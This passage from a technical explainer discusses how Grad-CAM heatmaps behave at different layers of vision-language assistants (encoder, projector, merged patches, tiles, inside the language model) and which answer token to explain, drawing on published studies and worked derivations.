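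Deleting the large vectors is risky. When Jiang and colleagues switched off the responsible neurons, the encoder's accuracy on ImageNet fell by about 20%. But moving the large activations into an added blank token left performance almost unchanged, and in an assistant it improved the match between the output text and the relevant image regions. A map made with the added token explains a slightly edited model, so the user should check that the edit hasn't changed the answer.

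### Assistants with several encoders

Some assistants pass the image through more than one encoder. *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?* (Xing, Kuo and colleagues, 2025) studies one such assistant, Cambrian, which has four: CLIP, SigLIP, DINOv2 and a convolutional network called ConvNeXt. Grad-CAM then gives one map per encoder, each with its own target layer and possibly its own grid. Each map shows the effect of changing one encoder's activations while the others stay fixed. If two encoders both detect a dog and either alone would be enough for the answer, both maps may be faint.

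The maps can be added only without averaging and before any ReLU or normalisation. They then all estimate contributions to the same score, so their sum has a clear meaning. A value from a coarse grid fills more pixels after enlargement, and dividing each value by the number of pixels it covers before adding the maps corrects for this.

Models that cut a large image into crops raise a similar problem, since each crop has its own grid that the user must match to its place in the full image. Because of such designs, Xing and colleagues consider matching internal features to image regions unreliable. Their method instead places a single mask over the input image, before any encoder, and adjusts it until it covers the regions that most affect the answer. This works with any number of encoders, produces one map, and takes an average of 7.4 seconds per example. Unlike separate Grad-CAM maps, however,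 it can't show which encoder the evidence came through.

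## What changes when the map is taken after the projector?

In LLaVA-1.5-7B, a map at the projector output has the same 24 × 24 grid as one at encoder block 23, but 4,096 channels instead of 1,024. How closely the two maps agree depends mainly on whether the projector is linear.

### A linear projector

Write $e_p$ for the vector that the encoder passes to the projector for patch $p$, and $t_p$ for the resulting visual token. In the original LLaVA, Liu and colleagues used a single trainable matrix $W$ for this step. With a bias $b$ added for generality,

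$$t_p = W e_p + b$$

By the chain rule, the gradient at $e_p$ is $W^\top$ times the gradient at $t_p$. Since $W^\top$ is the same for every patch, it comes out of the average. With $\alpha^e$ and $\alpha^t$ for the pooled weights at the encoder output and the projector output,

$$\alpha^e = W^\top \alpha^t$$

Before the ReLU, the map at the encoder output is therefore

$$\alpha^e \cdot e_p = \alpha^t \cdot W e_p = \alpha^t \cdot t_p - \alpha^t \cdot b$$

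The term $\alpha^t \cdot t_p$ is the projector map, and $\alpha^t \cdot b$ is constant across patches. The projector and encoder maps therefore rank the patches in the same order, but the ReLU clips them at different points. Suppose three patches have values of 5, 3 and 1 at the projector output, and the constant is 2. Their encoder values are then 3, 1 and −1, so the ReLU sets the third to zero. If the constant were 6, the whole encoder map would be blank. Without the ReLU, min-max normalisation makes the two maps identical, because subtracting the minimum removes the constant.

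The projector formula in the original LLaVA paper has no bias, and without one the maps agree even with the ReLU. Some models outside the LLaVA family also use linear projectors. *PaliGemma* (2024) describes a 3-billion-parameter model that does.

The result holds only if both averages run over the same patches. It fails if the average at the language model's input covers the whole sequence, because the text positions there have no counterpart in the encoder.

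Without averaging, the two maps differ by $g^t_p \cdot b$, where $g^t_p$ is the gradient at token $p$. This can vary from patch to patch, so the ranking can change. The reason is that each map estimates the effect of setting a vector to zero, and a zero vector in the encoder becomes the token $b$, not a zero token. Measuring each vector against the average over the patches solves this:

$$g^e_p \cdot (e_p - \bar e) = g^t_p \cdot (t_p - \bar t)$$

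The bias cancels in $t_p - \bar t$, so the two sides agree exactly at every patch.

Applying the ReLU to each channel removes any such guarantee, because the result depends on which directions the model uses as channels. In the earlier example, the early ReLU gives 3 for a token (3, 3) with gradient (1, −1). If $W$ only rotates the space by 45 degrees, the same patch can have the encoder vector (4.24, 0) and the gradient (0, −1.41), and the early ReLU gives 0.

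### The two-layer projector of LLaVA-1.5

Liu and colleagues replaced the single matrix with a two-layer network in LLaVA-1.5. Gröger, Ouerghemi and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Projector Training in Multimodal LLMs*, write it as

$$t_p = W_2\,\phi(W_1 e_p + b_1) + b_2$$

where $\phi$ is the GELU function, a smooth relative of the ReLU that leaves large positive values almost unchanged and pushes large negative ones towards zero. The gradient at the encoder output is now

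$$g^e_p = W_1^\top\, \mathrm{diag}\big(\phi'(W_1 e_p + b_1)\big)\, W_2^\top\, g^t_p$$

The middle factor depends on the patch, so it no longer comes out of the average.

A small example shows that this can reverse the ranking. Suppose both matrices are the identity, there are no biases, and the score is the sum of all entries of all tokens. Patch A has the encoder vector (2, −3) and patch B has (1, 1).

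| Map | Patch A | Patch B |
|---|---|---|
| Projector output | 1.95 | 1.68 |
| Encoder output, averaged gradients | 0.56 | 1.62 |
| Encoder output, no averaging | 2.21 | 2.17 |

The projector values are exact here because the score is their sum. At patch A, GELU reduces the −3 to almost nothing, so that entry hardly affects the score. But the averaged encoder map gives the second channel a weight of 0.54, mostly because of patch B, and multiplies that weight by patch A's −3.

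The same thing could happen with the yellow shirt and the yellow SUV. If the encoder map were stronger on the SUV and the projector map on the shirt, the disagreement would come from applying a straight-line approximation on either side of a curved function, not from the model using the image differently at the two layers. Both maps explain the same answer from the same forward pass, and the projector works on each patch separately, so it can't move information from the shirt to the SUV.

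Some evidence suggests that the projector's nonlinearity matters little to what these models can do. *PaliGemma* reports average scores of 77.2 with a linear projector and 77.1 with a two-layer one when the whole model was trained. When only the projector was trained in the first stage, the linear one scored a point higher (70.7 against 69.7). Gröger and colleagues found that 10 to 20% of the usual image-caption pairs gave most of the benefit of projector training, and concluded that this stage performs only a coarse alignment. These results concern accuracy, though, and a nonlinearity that hardly affects accuracy may still change a heatmap.

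### Why use the projector output?

In a simple pipeline, such as that of LLaVA-1.5 or Qwen2.5-VL, everything the language model receives from the image passes through the projector output. According to *A failure of Imagination* (2026), Qwen2.5-VL's visual tokens enter the context like the embedding of any other token. At the projector output, visual tokens have not yet exchanged information with the text, or with each other inside the language model.

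In LLaVA-1.5, the encoder output is equally complete, but a map taken there also has to approximate the projector, so the projector output is the better default. Taking the map after the projector doesn't undo any mixing inside the encoder, and a background patch with a very large vector can still produce a misleading token.

*What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) classifies about 40% of the visual tokens entering the language model as "sink" or "dead" tokens, whose content is independent of the image. Dead tokens have almost no influence on the model. Sink tokens attract attention, so one of them could be bright in a map. That would mean the answer depended on having such a vector in the sequence, but it wouldn't show whether that part of the picture mattered.

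When a normalisation step removes a vector's size, maps without averaging can also suffer from the cancellation that leaves them almost blank in a plain classifier. Each block of the language model normalises the hidden state before attention, so an important patch can look dark if its token is much larger than anything the blocks add to it. This is a realistic concern because *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* found that tokens with real image content have norms similar to those of hidden states in the middle of the language model, not those of its input embeddings. The cancellation can pass back through the projector to the encoder output. Measuring each token against the average token, as in the formula above, avoids it, because the difference between a token and the average usually points in a different direction from the token itself.

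### Merged patches

Many newer assistants combine neighbouring patches before the language model. The Qwen team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a two-layer network that compresses each 2 × 2 block of patches into one visual token. The InternVL models combine patches with an operation called pixel shuffle. *LaCo* (2025) explains that this operation joins the vectors of a block end to end, and a two-layer network then maps the long vector to a token. *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* explains that this reduces a 32 × 32 grid to 16 × 16 in InternVL3.5.

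The grid at the projector output is therefore coarser than the encoder's. The sizes below refer to the resized image that the model receives. The Qwen3.5 values are the defaults in Hugging Face's documentation.

| Model | Encoder patch (pixels) | Patches per visual token | Area per visual token (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 14 × 14 | 1 | 14 × 14 |
| InternVL3.5 | 14 × 14 | 2 × 2 | 28 × 28 |
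| Qwen3.5 | 16 × 16 | 2 × 2 | 32 × 32 |

Merging also changes the derivation. Even if the merger were linear, it would have a separate matrix for each corner of the block. For block $m$ with patches $e_{m,1}$ to $e_{m,4}$,

$$t_m = \sum_{j=1}^{4} W_j\, e_{m,j} + b$$

Averaging the gradients over all the patches gives the weights $\tfrac14 \sum_j W_j^\top \alpha^t$, which blend the four matrices, so the two maps no longer agree. Averaging separately over the top-left patches, the top-right patches, and so on fixes this. Each corner then has the weights $W_j^\top \alpha^t$, and the four patch values in a block add up to the token's value minus the usual constant.

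Either layer can be used. The projector output is simpler, but the encoder output can show which of the four patches in a block mattered, which may be important for small print or distant objects. Anyone using the encoder output needs to check the patch order, because some implementations store the four patches of a block next to each other, and arranging those vectors row by row scrambles the map.

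Qwen3-VL accepts images at their own resolution, so the grid also changes from image to image. With Qwen3.5's default settings, an image 1,024 pixels wide and 768 high gives 32 columns and 24 rows, or 768 tokens. The same 768 values would also fit into 24 columns and 32 rows without an error, so the code should read the grid's dimensions from the image processor instead of guessing them from the token count. Some models mark the ends of rows. *Granite Embedding Vision R2* (2026), which describes a model for document search, reports a newline embedding after each row of patches. If such a marker has its own position in the sequence, the user needs to remove it, or each row will shift one place further than the row above.

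### Tiles and a thumbnail

A large image may need several grids. *How Far Are We to GPT-4V?* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced InternVL 1.5, which cuts the image into tiles of 448 × 448 pixels and adds a thumbnail of the whole image, shrunk to the same size. In the paper's example, the model resizes an 800 × 1,300 image to 896 × 1,344, which makes 2 × 3 tiles. With the thumbnail, that gives seven grids of 16 × 16, or 1,792 visual tokens. InternVL3.5 keeps this scheme.

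To rebuild the map, the user puts the six tile grids back in their original positions, which gives 32 × 48 values, and stretches the thumbnail's grid to the original proportions. Each thumbnail token then covers the same area as six tile tokens, so the user should divide each thumbnail value by six before adding the two maps. As with maps from several encoders, the user can add them only if the gradients were not averaged and no ReLU has been applied. If the gradients are averaged, the user should apply one set of channel weights to all seven grids. The user should also normalise only after combining the grids, because otherwise a tile of empty sky would have a spot as bright as the tile that decided the answer.

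Showing the thumbnail separately from the tiles is often more informative. The encoder processes each tile on its own, so at the projector output a token from one tile can't contain information from another. A bright tile is therefore good evidence that something inside it mattered, but a thumbnail token may hold information from anywhere in the image. An object that is clear in both the thumbnail and a tile may look faint in both maps, as with two encoders.

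InternVL3.5-Flash produces grids of different sizes because a router gives each tile either 256 tokens or 64, depending on its content (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025, *InternVL3.5*). A token in a 64-token tile covers 56 × 56 pixels, four times the area of a token in a 256-token tile, so its total contribution may be larger just because it covers more of the image. Dividing each token's contribution by the area it covers makes the tiles comparable.

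Xing and colleagues avoid this bookkeeping in their masking method by rewriting the cropping step so that gradients can pass through it. A single mask over the full image can then apply to every crop.

### Learned queries

In BLIP-2, the module between the encoder and the language model is a Q-Former. It has a fixed set of learned vectors, called queries, each of which gathers information from all the patches through attention. A map taken at its output has one value per query. The values aren't arranged in rows and columns, so they can't form a picture.

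In InstructBLIP, a later model in the same line, the Q-Former extracts image features based on the user's instruction, according to *MMNeuron* (2024), so the text influences those features before they reach the language model. The encoder output remains usable for Grad-CAM in both models, because it still has a grid and the gradient can pass back to it through the Q-Former.

A map taken from the encoder, before the projector, can locate an object more precisely than the language model can. Theodoridis and colleagues cite an earlier study of two Q-Former projectors, neither of which preserved fine spatial detail. An encoder map might pick out a pedestrian exactly, even though the language model receives only rough information about where the pedestrian is.

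Some query-based projectors keep the grid. *TokenPacker* (2024) ties each query to a fixed square of the image, so its output can form a map, as merged patches can. Its queries also draw on several encoder layers. A map at the projector output includes all of these routes, while a map at a late encoder layer misses those that branch off earlier. Q-Formers are now less common. *LLaVA Steering* (2024) names the BLIP, Qwen-VL and InternVL series as families that once relied on them and have since moved to other designs.

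### Image features that enter at later layers

Some models, such as Flamingo and Llama 3.2 Vision, never put visual tokens into the language model's sequence. Instead, text positions access the image vectors through cross-attention at several layers. If one set of projected vectors feeds all of these layers, the gradient at those vectors sums the effects of all the layers, so the map is complete. A map taken at the input to a single cross-attention layer would miss the effects of the others. The language model's hidden states can't be used for a map, because none of them corresponds to an image patch.

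Qwen3-VL places visual tokens from its main merger in the input sequence and also adds visual features inside the language model, a design called DeepStack. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* says these features come from three levels of the vision encoder, pass through separate mergers, and are added to the hidden states of the first three language-model layers. A map at the main merger's output therefore covers only one of the four routes by which visual information reaches the language model.

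All four mergers produce vectors on the same grid, so the user can add their contributions. With $t^{(0)}_p$ for the main merger's output and $t^{(1)}_p$ to $t^{(3)}_p$ for the injections,

$$M_p = \sum_{s=0}^{3} g^{(s)}_p \cdot t^{(s)}_p$$

where each gradient belongs to the vector beside it. The ReLU, if the user wants one, comes after the sum. The alternative is an encoder block at or before the earliest of the three levels, because the gradient there includes every later branch. But such a block is further from the answer, which makes the straight-line approximation worse. The hidden states after the third injection contain all four sets of features, but the text positions have already drawn on the visual tokens in the first layers, and a map there misses that part.

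The exact version of a model is worth checking. Qwen3.5 still merges patches but has dropped DeepStack, according to *Revisiting Change VQA in Remote Sensing* (2026), so its merger output is complete again. Researchers can also add injections to an old model. *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* takes features from every fourth encoder layer of LLaVA-1.5 and feeds them into every fourth block of the language model. The formula above doesn't apply directly to that version, because the features pass through learned gates before entering the language model.

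### Models without a vision encoder

Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes one model without a vision encoder, the 12-billion-parameter version. This model cuts the image into patches of 48 × 48 pixels, multiplies each patch's colour values by one large matrix, adds a position embedding, and normalises the result. *From Pixels to Words* (2026) traces this approach to earlier models such as Fuyu and EVE.

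All image information still passes through the projection, and each token comes from a single patch, so a map there locates evidence more strictly than any encoder map. But the channels represent little more than colours and simple patterns. Ogata and Nakashima (2026), in *Virtual Encoders in Multimodal Transformers*, trained linear classifiers to recognise 31 concepts, such as a cow or a siren, from the hidden states at the image positions. In Gemma 4 12B, accuracy rose from 8.4% at the projection output, where chance is about 3%, to 95.5% at layer 21 of the language model. Qwen3-VL, which has an encoder, reached 94.2% at the language model's input.

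With averaged gradients, a map at Gemma's projection output can give weight to "brown" or "striped" but very little to "cow". The position embedding can also produce a pattern across the map, even for a blank image.

Layers inside the language model are a better choice, but only up to a certain depth. Ogata and Nakashima added strong noise to all the image positions, one layer at a time, and asked the model whether the thing in the picture was alive. Noise at any layer up to about the 23rd reduced accuracy to what the model would get by always giving the more common answer. Noise at later layers had no effect on accuracy, so maps from those layers would show positions that the answer no longer depends on. For Gemma 4 12B, a layer shortly before the 23rd, such as layer 21, is a reasonable place to start. That number is based on one yes-or-no question and 124 images. The classifiers also used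 an average over all image positions, so their accuracy doesn't show that the information about a cow is still at the cow's patches.

The best layer will also differ between models. The classifiers did best at layer 23 in EVE and layer 32 in Fuyu. In Chameleon, which turns the image into codes from a fixed list, their performance peaked at layer 8 and then declined.

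## What does a map taken inside the language model show?

A map taken inside the language model shows which visual tokens the answer still depended on after a particular block. After the last block, visual tokens no longer affect the answer, yet two published methods place the target layer in that block.

### Why the last block gives no gradient

In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the logit of an answer token $v$ comes from the last position in the sequence, $N$:

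$$z_v = w_v \cdot \hat h_N$$

Here $\hat h_N$ is the output of block 32 at position $N$ after the final normalisation, and $w_v$ is the output vector of token $v$, its row in the output matrix. As Zhang, Yadav and colleagues point out in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, attention is the only part of a transformer layer that lets positions exchange information. Once attention in block 32 has run, a visual token therefore has no route left to position $N$, and

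$$\frac{\partial z_v}{\partial h_p^{32}} = 0 \quad \text{at every visual position } p$$

This zero is exact, and it applies to everything block 32 computes at the visual positions from the attention output onwards, including the normalisation after attention and the feed-forward network. The same holds for longer answers, because the logits of their later tokens also come from text positions.

The last usable hidden state is the input to block 32, $h_p^{31}$, because attention in that block can still use it. Even there, Grad-CAM without gradient averaging gives an almost blank map if the ReLU is applied last, because of the same cancellation as in a plain classifier. Taking the activations just after the normalisation at the start of block 32 avoids the problem.

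### Where a non-zero map can come from

Cheng and colleagues computed their LLaVA maps at the language model's last layer and averaged the gradients over the image grid. If "last layer" means the output of the last block, the map is all zeros.

Their scoring method would not reveal this. It keeps every pixel whose value is at or above a chosen quantile of the map, then measures how much of the kept area falls on a surgical instrument. If the map is all zeros, every pixel passes, so the score is the share of the image that the instruments cover. Whether this affected the LLaVA results depends on which layer the code treats as the last.

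In the LLaVA-CAM paper, Zhang and colleagues report that many features contribute at layer 32 of LLaVA-1.5. This is puzzling because they take the activations after the normalisation that follows attention, where the visual tokens of block 32 have no gradient, so the channel weights must come from somewhere else. The paper doesn't define how the gradients become weights, so the two explanations below are inferences from its formulas.

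One possibility is that the gradients are averaged over the whole sequence. The weights for the visual tokens would then come from the answer position, which does have a gradient.

The other is that the target score includes logits at the visual positions. A language model can compute logits at every position, and code that sums the logits for "yellow" across all of them gives each visual token a gradient from its own logit. Zhang and colleagues define the score as a sum over "n tokens" but don't say which positions these occupy, so the sum could include the visual ones.

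Either way, the map has bright patches even though the answer's logit does not depend on the mapped activations. Both teams have released their code, and anyone reproducing their maps should check it to see which positions enter the average and the score.

### The last layer as a logit lens

At the normalised final state, it is possible to work out exactly what whole-sequence averaging produces. Only position $N$ has a gradient, and that gradient is $w_v$. In a sequence of $T$ positions the average is $w_v/T$, so

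$$M_p = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\frac{1}{T}\, w_v \cdot \hat h_p\Big)$$

The product $w_v \cdot \hat h_p$ is the logit the model gives token $v$ at position $p$, so the map is a logit-lens reading. The logit lens applies the model's output layer directly to a hidden state to show which words that state makes most likely. If the score instead sums the logits of $v$ over all positions, the gradient at every position is $w_v$ and the map changes only by a constant factor.

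In *Token Activation Map to Visually Explain Multimodal LLMs*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) start from this formula, multiplying each visual token's final state by the answer token's output vector and applying a ReLU. They then correct for the influence of earlier words. They also state that Grad-CAM is equivalent to the older CAM method in assistants because the gradient depends only on the classifier weights. The two methods have identical scores in their comparison.

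That equivalence holds only at the normalised final state, and only if the answer position supplies the channel weights. If the user averages the gradients over the visual positions alone, Grad-CAM gives a blank map but CAM does not. At earlier layers, the gradient also depends on the blocks between that layer and the final state.

The two methods even differ just before the final normalisation. In LLaVA-1.5's language model, this step divides each vector by its root mean square $r_p$ and rescales the channels. Differentiating through it gives the following map, before the ReLU and apart from a constant factor:

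$$\frac{r_p}{r_N}\Big(z_v^{(p)} - z_v\cos\theta_p\Big)$$

where $z_v^{(p)}$ is the logit of token $v$ at position $p$, and $\theta_p$ is the angle between the hidden states at $p$ and $N$. If the answer's logit is positive, a patch loses value when its state points in a similar direction to the state at the answer position.

In LLaVA-1.5, the last-layer logit-lens map for "yellow" shows how strongly the model would favour "yellow" as the next token if the input stopped at each patch. Logit-lens maps don't show what the answer depended on. The map for "yellow" is identical whether the question is about the man's shirt, the SUV or the weather, because neither the states of the visual tokens nor the output vector for "yellow" depends on the question. The shirt and the SUV might both light up, and the map couldn't show which of them led to the answer.

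Such maps can look convincing because visual tokens often come to resemble words for their own patch. Neo and colleagues applied the logit lens to LLaVA-1.5 on 170 photographs with large objects. At the best layer for each photograph, an average of 23.7% of the object's patches had the object's name as their top word. That layer was on average about the 26th of 33, counting the input to the first block, so the last layer is not usually the best one to read. For Qwen2-VL-2B, the average was 6.5%, at about layer 25 of 29.

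Some of the remaining patches give more specific words. On a patterned sweater, Neo and colleagues found "cross" and "diam", presumably the beginning of "diamond". A map for the word "sweater" could be weak at those patches even though the model has recognised what is there.

Other readings have no effect on the answer. In a picture of apples, some background patches decoded to numbers, possibly a count. When Neo and colleagues replaced these tokens with an average token, the model's description stayed the same and the numbers still appeared in the logit lens. A last-layer map for a number word could therefore highlight background patches that did not affect the answer.

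### How the map changes with depth

Below the last block's attention, visual tokens have gradients of their own. Write $g_p^l$ for the gradient of the answer's logit with respect to the hidden state $h_p^l$. The chain rule gives

$$g_p^{l-1} = \sum_{q \ge p}\left(\frac{\partial h_q^{l}}{\partial h_p^{l-1}}\right)^{\!\top} g_q^{l}$$

The terms with $q \neq p$ exist only because position $q$ attends to position $p$ in block $l$. At the top of the model, only the answer position has a gradient. Further down, a visual token gains a gradient when a later position attends to it in a way that affects the answer. The map after block $l$ therefore reflects only what later blocks take from the visual tokens.

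Suppose a visual token holds the value 5 throughout a three-block model. A text position adds 0.8 times that value to its own in block 1, 0.1 times in block 2 and nothing in block 3. The score is the text position's final value.

| Where the map is taken | Gradient at the visual token | Gradient × activation |
|---|---|---|
| Before block 1 | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| After block 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| After block 2 | 0 | 0 |

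The token still holds the value 5 after block 2, but changing it there has no effect because the text position already has a copy. Gradients at visual positions therefore shrink with depth, and normalising each map hides this.

LLaVA-CAM's maps are broadly consistent with this. For science questions, the maps scattered in the deep layers, but for questions about text in an image or whether an object was present, the maps stayed on the relevant area from the first layer into much deeper ones. The scattered maps could be weak leftover gradients that normalisation scaled up to full brightness. Comparing the raw maxima at each layer would settle this.

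Zhang and colleagues prefer the normalisation after attention because of how its maps look, and they attribute that look to normalised features being more stable. Normalisation also shrinks unusually long token vectors, which could make a map look cleaner without making it more faithful.

An experiment that doesn't use heatmaps provides stronger evidence. Zhang and colleagues removed all 576 image tokens from LLaVA-1.5-7B at a chosen layer and looked for the depth at which removal stopped reducing performance, which they call the "information flow cliff layer". They measured performance on ScienceQA (science questions), TextVQA (questions about text in images), POPE (yes-or-no questions about whether an object is present), and captions scored with CHAIR, which measures how often a caption mentions objects that are not in the image.

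| Test | Cliff layer | Score with all image tokens | Score with removal at the cliff layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA, accuracy | 12 | 65.00% | 66.48% |
| TextVQA, accuracy | 18 | 59.34% | 60.02% |
| POPE, accuracy | 22 or 24 | 84.70% | 85.51% |
| Captions, CHAIR (lower is better) | about 30 | 13.80 | 13.80 |

The paper gives both numbers for POPE in different places. The small gains in accuracy don't mean much, because the cliff layer is by definition one where removal does no harm. The depths are more informative, and suggest that a map from layer 20 could still be meaningful for a yes-or-no question about an object, but that this layer is too late for a typical science question. Five other models, including Qwen-VL and InternVL, showed the same general pattern, though Zhang and colleagues tested no model larger than about 7 billion parameters.

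However, accuracy is only a rough measure of how much the model depends on the image. In one test, the model answered 47.5% of questions correctly without any image tokens, and some questions, such as one about the capital of Nebraska, didn't need a picture. CHAIR has a similar weakness, since a vaguer caption could get the same score.

Maps are strong at layer 32, and attention to image tokens rises there too. Zhang and colleagues speculate that the model uses the image again at this layer before it answers. In the removal experiment, however, accuracy on science questions held even though image tokens were gone from layer 12 onwards. Using the image again at layer 32 is therefore unnecessary for those answers, at least on average.

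### When does image content reach the text?

Other studies have traced the transfer by cutting connections inside the model. Zhang, Yadav and colleagues used attention knockout, which stops one group of positions from drawing on another in a window of nine layers, and measured how far the probability of the correct answer fell. Their main results are for LLaVA-1.5-13B, which has 40 layers, on six types of question that the tested models mostly answered correctly.

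Blocking the flow of information from the image to the question lowered the answer's probability by about 60% on average when the window of blocked layers was centred on layers 0 to 4. A second, smaller fall came around layer 10, averaging about 21% for four of the six question types. Most of the first fall came from patches outside the objects in the question, and most of the second came from patches showing those objects. In the middle layers, the combined image and question information then moved from the question to the last position. Blocking the direct route from the image to the last position had a negligible effect for most question types.

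A Grad-CAM map taken after the first transfer but before the second should look more focused on the object, because the contribution of the surrounding patches has already moved into the text. It would look more plausible than a map from an earlier layer while leaving out context that the answer depended on. The nine-layer windows make it hard to say exactly at which layer such maps would begin, and LLaVA-1.5-7B showed less of the early flow from surrounding patches.

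Neo and colleagues found a later and more direct route in the 7-billion-parameter model. They asked questions such as what was on a bed and began the model's reply with "It is a", so that the next word had to name the object. When they blocked the last position from drawing on the object's tokens and their immediate neighbours in layers 15 to 24, performance fell to 82% of its original level. Blocking the same connection in layers 1 to 10 had no effect. When they blocked it in every layer, performance was still 67% of the original, so much of the information must have arrived by other routes.

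Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) identified a likely route from the image to the answer in *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models*. They asked ten models to name the main object in an image and estimated how much each attention head (one of several attention operations run in parallel within a layer) contributed. The important heads were mostly in the middle to late layers. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, they carried image content to the final colon of the prompt and to the word "ASSISTANT" before it, which marks the start of the model's turn, but hardly any to the words of the question. When the most important heads were active and image content could reach only these few positions, the answer kept 97.7% of its logit.

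These results conflict less than they seem to. Kim and colleagues always asked for the main object without naming it, whereas Zhang, Yadav and colleagues used questions that named specific things. The results also depend on whether an experiment counts the word "ASSISTANT" as part of the question, as separate text, or not at all. An experiment that blocks only the final position will miss any information that arrives through the positions just before it.

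The methods also differ in how much they disturb the model. Attention knockout sets the attention between the chosen positions to zero. Kim and colleagues argue that this can push a model into states it would never normally reach, so they substituted average image content instead. Some of the 60% drop in the early layers could therefore come from the disturbance itself. A gradient avoids that problem because it measures the effect of a very small change, but it can miss an effect that appears only when a connection is removed completely.

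Results from newer models don't point to a single answer either. In Ogata and Nakashima's noise experiment on Gemma 4 12B, the model's answer stopped depending on the image positions after about layer 23. *Large Vision–Language Models Get Lost in Attention* (Xi, Tian and colleagues, 2026) studied 15 models and found that replacing learned attention weights with preset values, such as random noise, gave similar or better results on most datasets. If performance depends so little on the exact weights, strong attention to a patch is poor evidence that the patch mattered.

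Users can look for the transfer in their own model by computing $\sum_p \lVert g_p^l\rVert\,\lVert h_p^l\rVert$ over the visual positions at each layer. The gradient alone can mislead because the length of the hidden states changes with depth. If the total falls sharply between two layers, much of the relevant content has probably moved between them. If the total is near zero, a map from that layer contains little signal, even if normalisation makes it look colourful.

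### Visual sink tokens

Kim and colleagues compared the attention each visual token received with its measured contribution to the answer. The correlation was 0.70 in LLaVA-1.5-7B, so attention was a reasonable guide overall, but many tokens with high attention had little importance. Their explanations include attention sinks, which attract a lot of attention but carry little useful information about the image, and tokens with real content that doesn't help to name the object.

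Gradients don't remove the problem. Suppose an attention head collects $o = \sum_p A_p v_p$, where $v_p$ is the content it takes from position $p$ and the weights $A_p$ add up to 1. With $s_p$ for the attention score before the softmax,

$$\frac{\partial o}{\partial s_p} = A_p\,(v_p - o)$$

If a sink has a weight of 0.6 and almost no content, the derivative is about $-0.6\,o$, so a small rise in the sink's score weakens everything the head collects from other tokens. The answer can therefore be very sensitive to the sink's vector even though the patch contributes almost nothing to it. If the sink's vector is also unusually long, averaged gradients can make the patch even brighter.

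Not every bright background patch is a sink. Kim and colleagues found that a few background tokens helped the model name the main object. They suggest that the vision encoder may store information about the whole image in these tokens, or that the language model may use their positions for storage. In both cases, the token matters regardless of its location in the picture.

The tokens at an object's own location still matter most for recognising it. Neo and colleagues replaced selected visual tokens in LLaVA-1.5 with an average token and counted how many correct identifications became wrong. Replacing the tokens whose vectors were unusually long, about three per image, made 5.13% of the correct descriptions wrong and none of the correct yes-or-no answers. Replacing the object's tokens and their immediate neighbours, about 33 per image, made 71.79% of the descriptions and 51.28% of the yes-or-no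 answers wrong. The larger number of tokens doesn't explain the difference, because replacing 40 random tokens made only 2.44% of the descriptions wrong and none of the yes-or-no answers.

Altering the pixels that correspond to a suspected sink is a more direct test of its content than replacing it with an average token, because the replacement also changes how much attention the token absorbs. If the answer's score hardly changes while the patch stays bright, the brightness is poor evidence that the image content there affected the answer.

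### Averaging maps from several layers

Averaging over layers, as Ji and colleagues did, seems to avoid the choice of a single one. But the average gives more weight to content that moves late. Suppose that the visual tokens' vectors stay the same from block to block and that the user takes a map, without averaging gradients, at the input to each of the 32 blocks. Content that reaches the text in block $m$ appears in the first $m$ maps and in none of the later ones. Its weight in the average is

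$$\frac{m}{32}$$

A patch whose content moves in block 24 therefore counts six times as much as one whose content moves in block 4, even if both affected the answer equally. In a model that takes in context first and the relevant objects later, the average would underweight the context. Real hidden states change between blocks, so the factor won't be exactly six, but the average still counts the same patch repeatedly.

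Rescaling the maps first wouldn't fix this. It would also give a layer where the visual tokens hardly affect the answer as much weight as one where the answer depends heavily on them.

The average should exclude the last block's output. If the gradients come only from the visual positions, that output adds zeros. If they come from the whole sequence, it adds something close to a logit-lens map, which shows what each patch would predict.

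In LLaVA-1.5, a map at the projector output includes every transfer without averaging, but the straight-line approximation then has to span the whole language model. With maps taken at a few of the layers before the cliff, the approximation spans fewer layers, and showing these maps separately with their raw maxima lets the reader see what changes with depth.

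## Which answer token should be explained?

An assistant computes new logits for each token of its answer, so each token can have its own map, even at the same target layer. Xing and colleagues asked LLaVA-OneVision, a successor to LLaVA-1.5, whether a dog's ears were erect or drooping. It answered "The ears of the dog are erect." A user could differentiate the score of one word or of all seven. If the question had been worded differently, the model could have given the same answer as an option letter or a "Yes".

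| Target | What the map explains |
|---|---|
| "The" | Why the reply opens with "The" and not, say, with "Erect" |
| "erect" | Why "erect" follows "The ears of the dog are" |
| "A", where the prompt lists "A. erect" | Why the model chose the letter assigned to "erect" |
| "Yes", after "Are the ears erect?" | Why the model agreed with the question |
| All seven words | Why the model produced this sentence, including its wording |

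"Erect" is the best target here. The opposite answer, "The ears of the dog are drooping", begins with the same six words, so a map for those words can't explain why the model chose one over the other. "Ears" and "dog" name things in the picture, but the model could have copied them from the question.

The first token can depend heavily on the image even when it doesn't contain the answer. When Xing and colleagues asked LLaVA-1.5 who had painted a picture, it replied "Yes, the painting was created by Leonardo da Vinci." When they fully blurred the picture, it replied "The image is a painting by the artist Vincent Van Gogh." The blur changed the opening word as well as the painter, and a map for "Yes" would mostly explain how the reply opens. The first token is the natural target only when it carries the content, as in the one-word answer "Yellow".

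Content words don't always produce a compact map. *Understanding How MLLMs Describe Artworks Using Token Activation Maps* (Fanelli, Cetinic and colleagues, 2026) studied 12,878 words and phrases from Qwen2-VL-2B's descriptions of 1,000 paintings. The brightest tenth of the map held 30.3% of the total activation for concrete objects, compared with 26.4% for words about style and 25.9% for words about mood. The differences are small but consistent, and they make sense because a phrase such as "dynamic brushstrokes" applies to much of the canvas. A diffuse map for such a phrase isn't necessarily a failure.

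### Why later word pieces and grammatical words depend little on the image

Once the model has written "Leon", the next token is almost certain to be "ardo", whatever the picture shows. In the Leonardo answer, the earlier text had already determined "ardo", "da", "V" and "inci", as well as "was", "by" and the punctuation, and Xing and colleagues found that blurring the image hardly changed the probabilities of these tokens.

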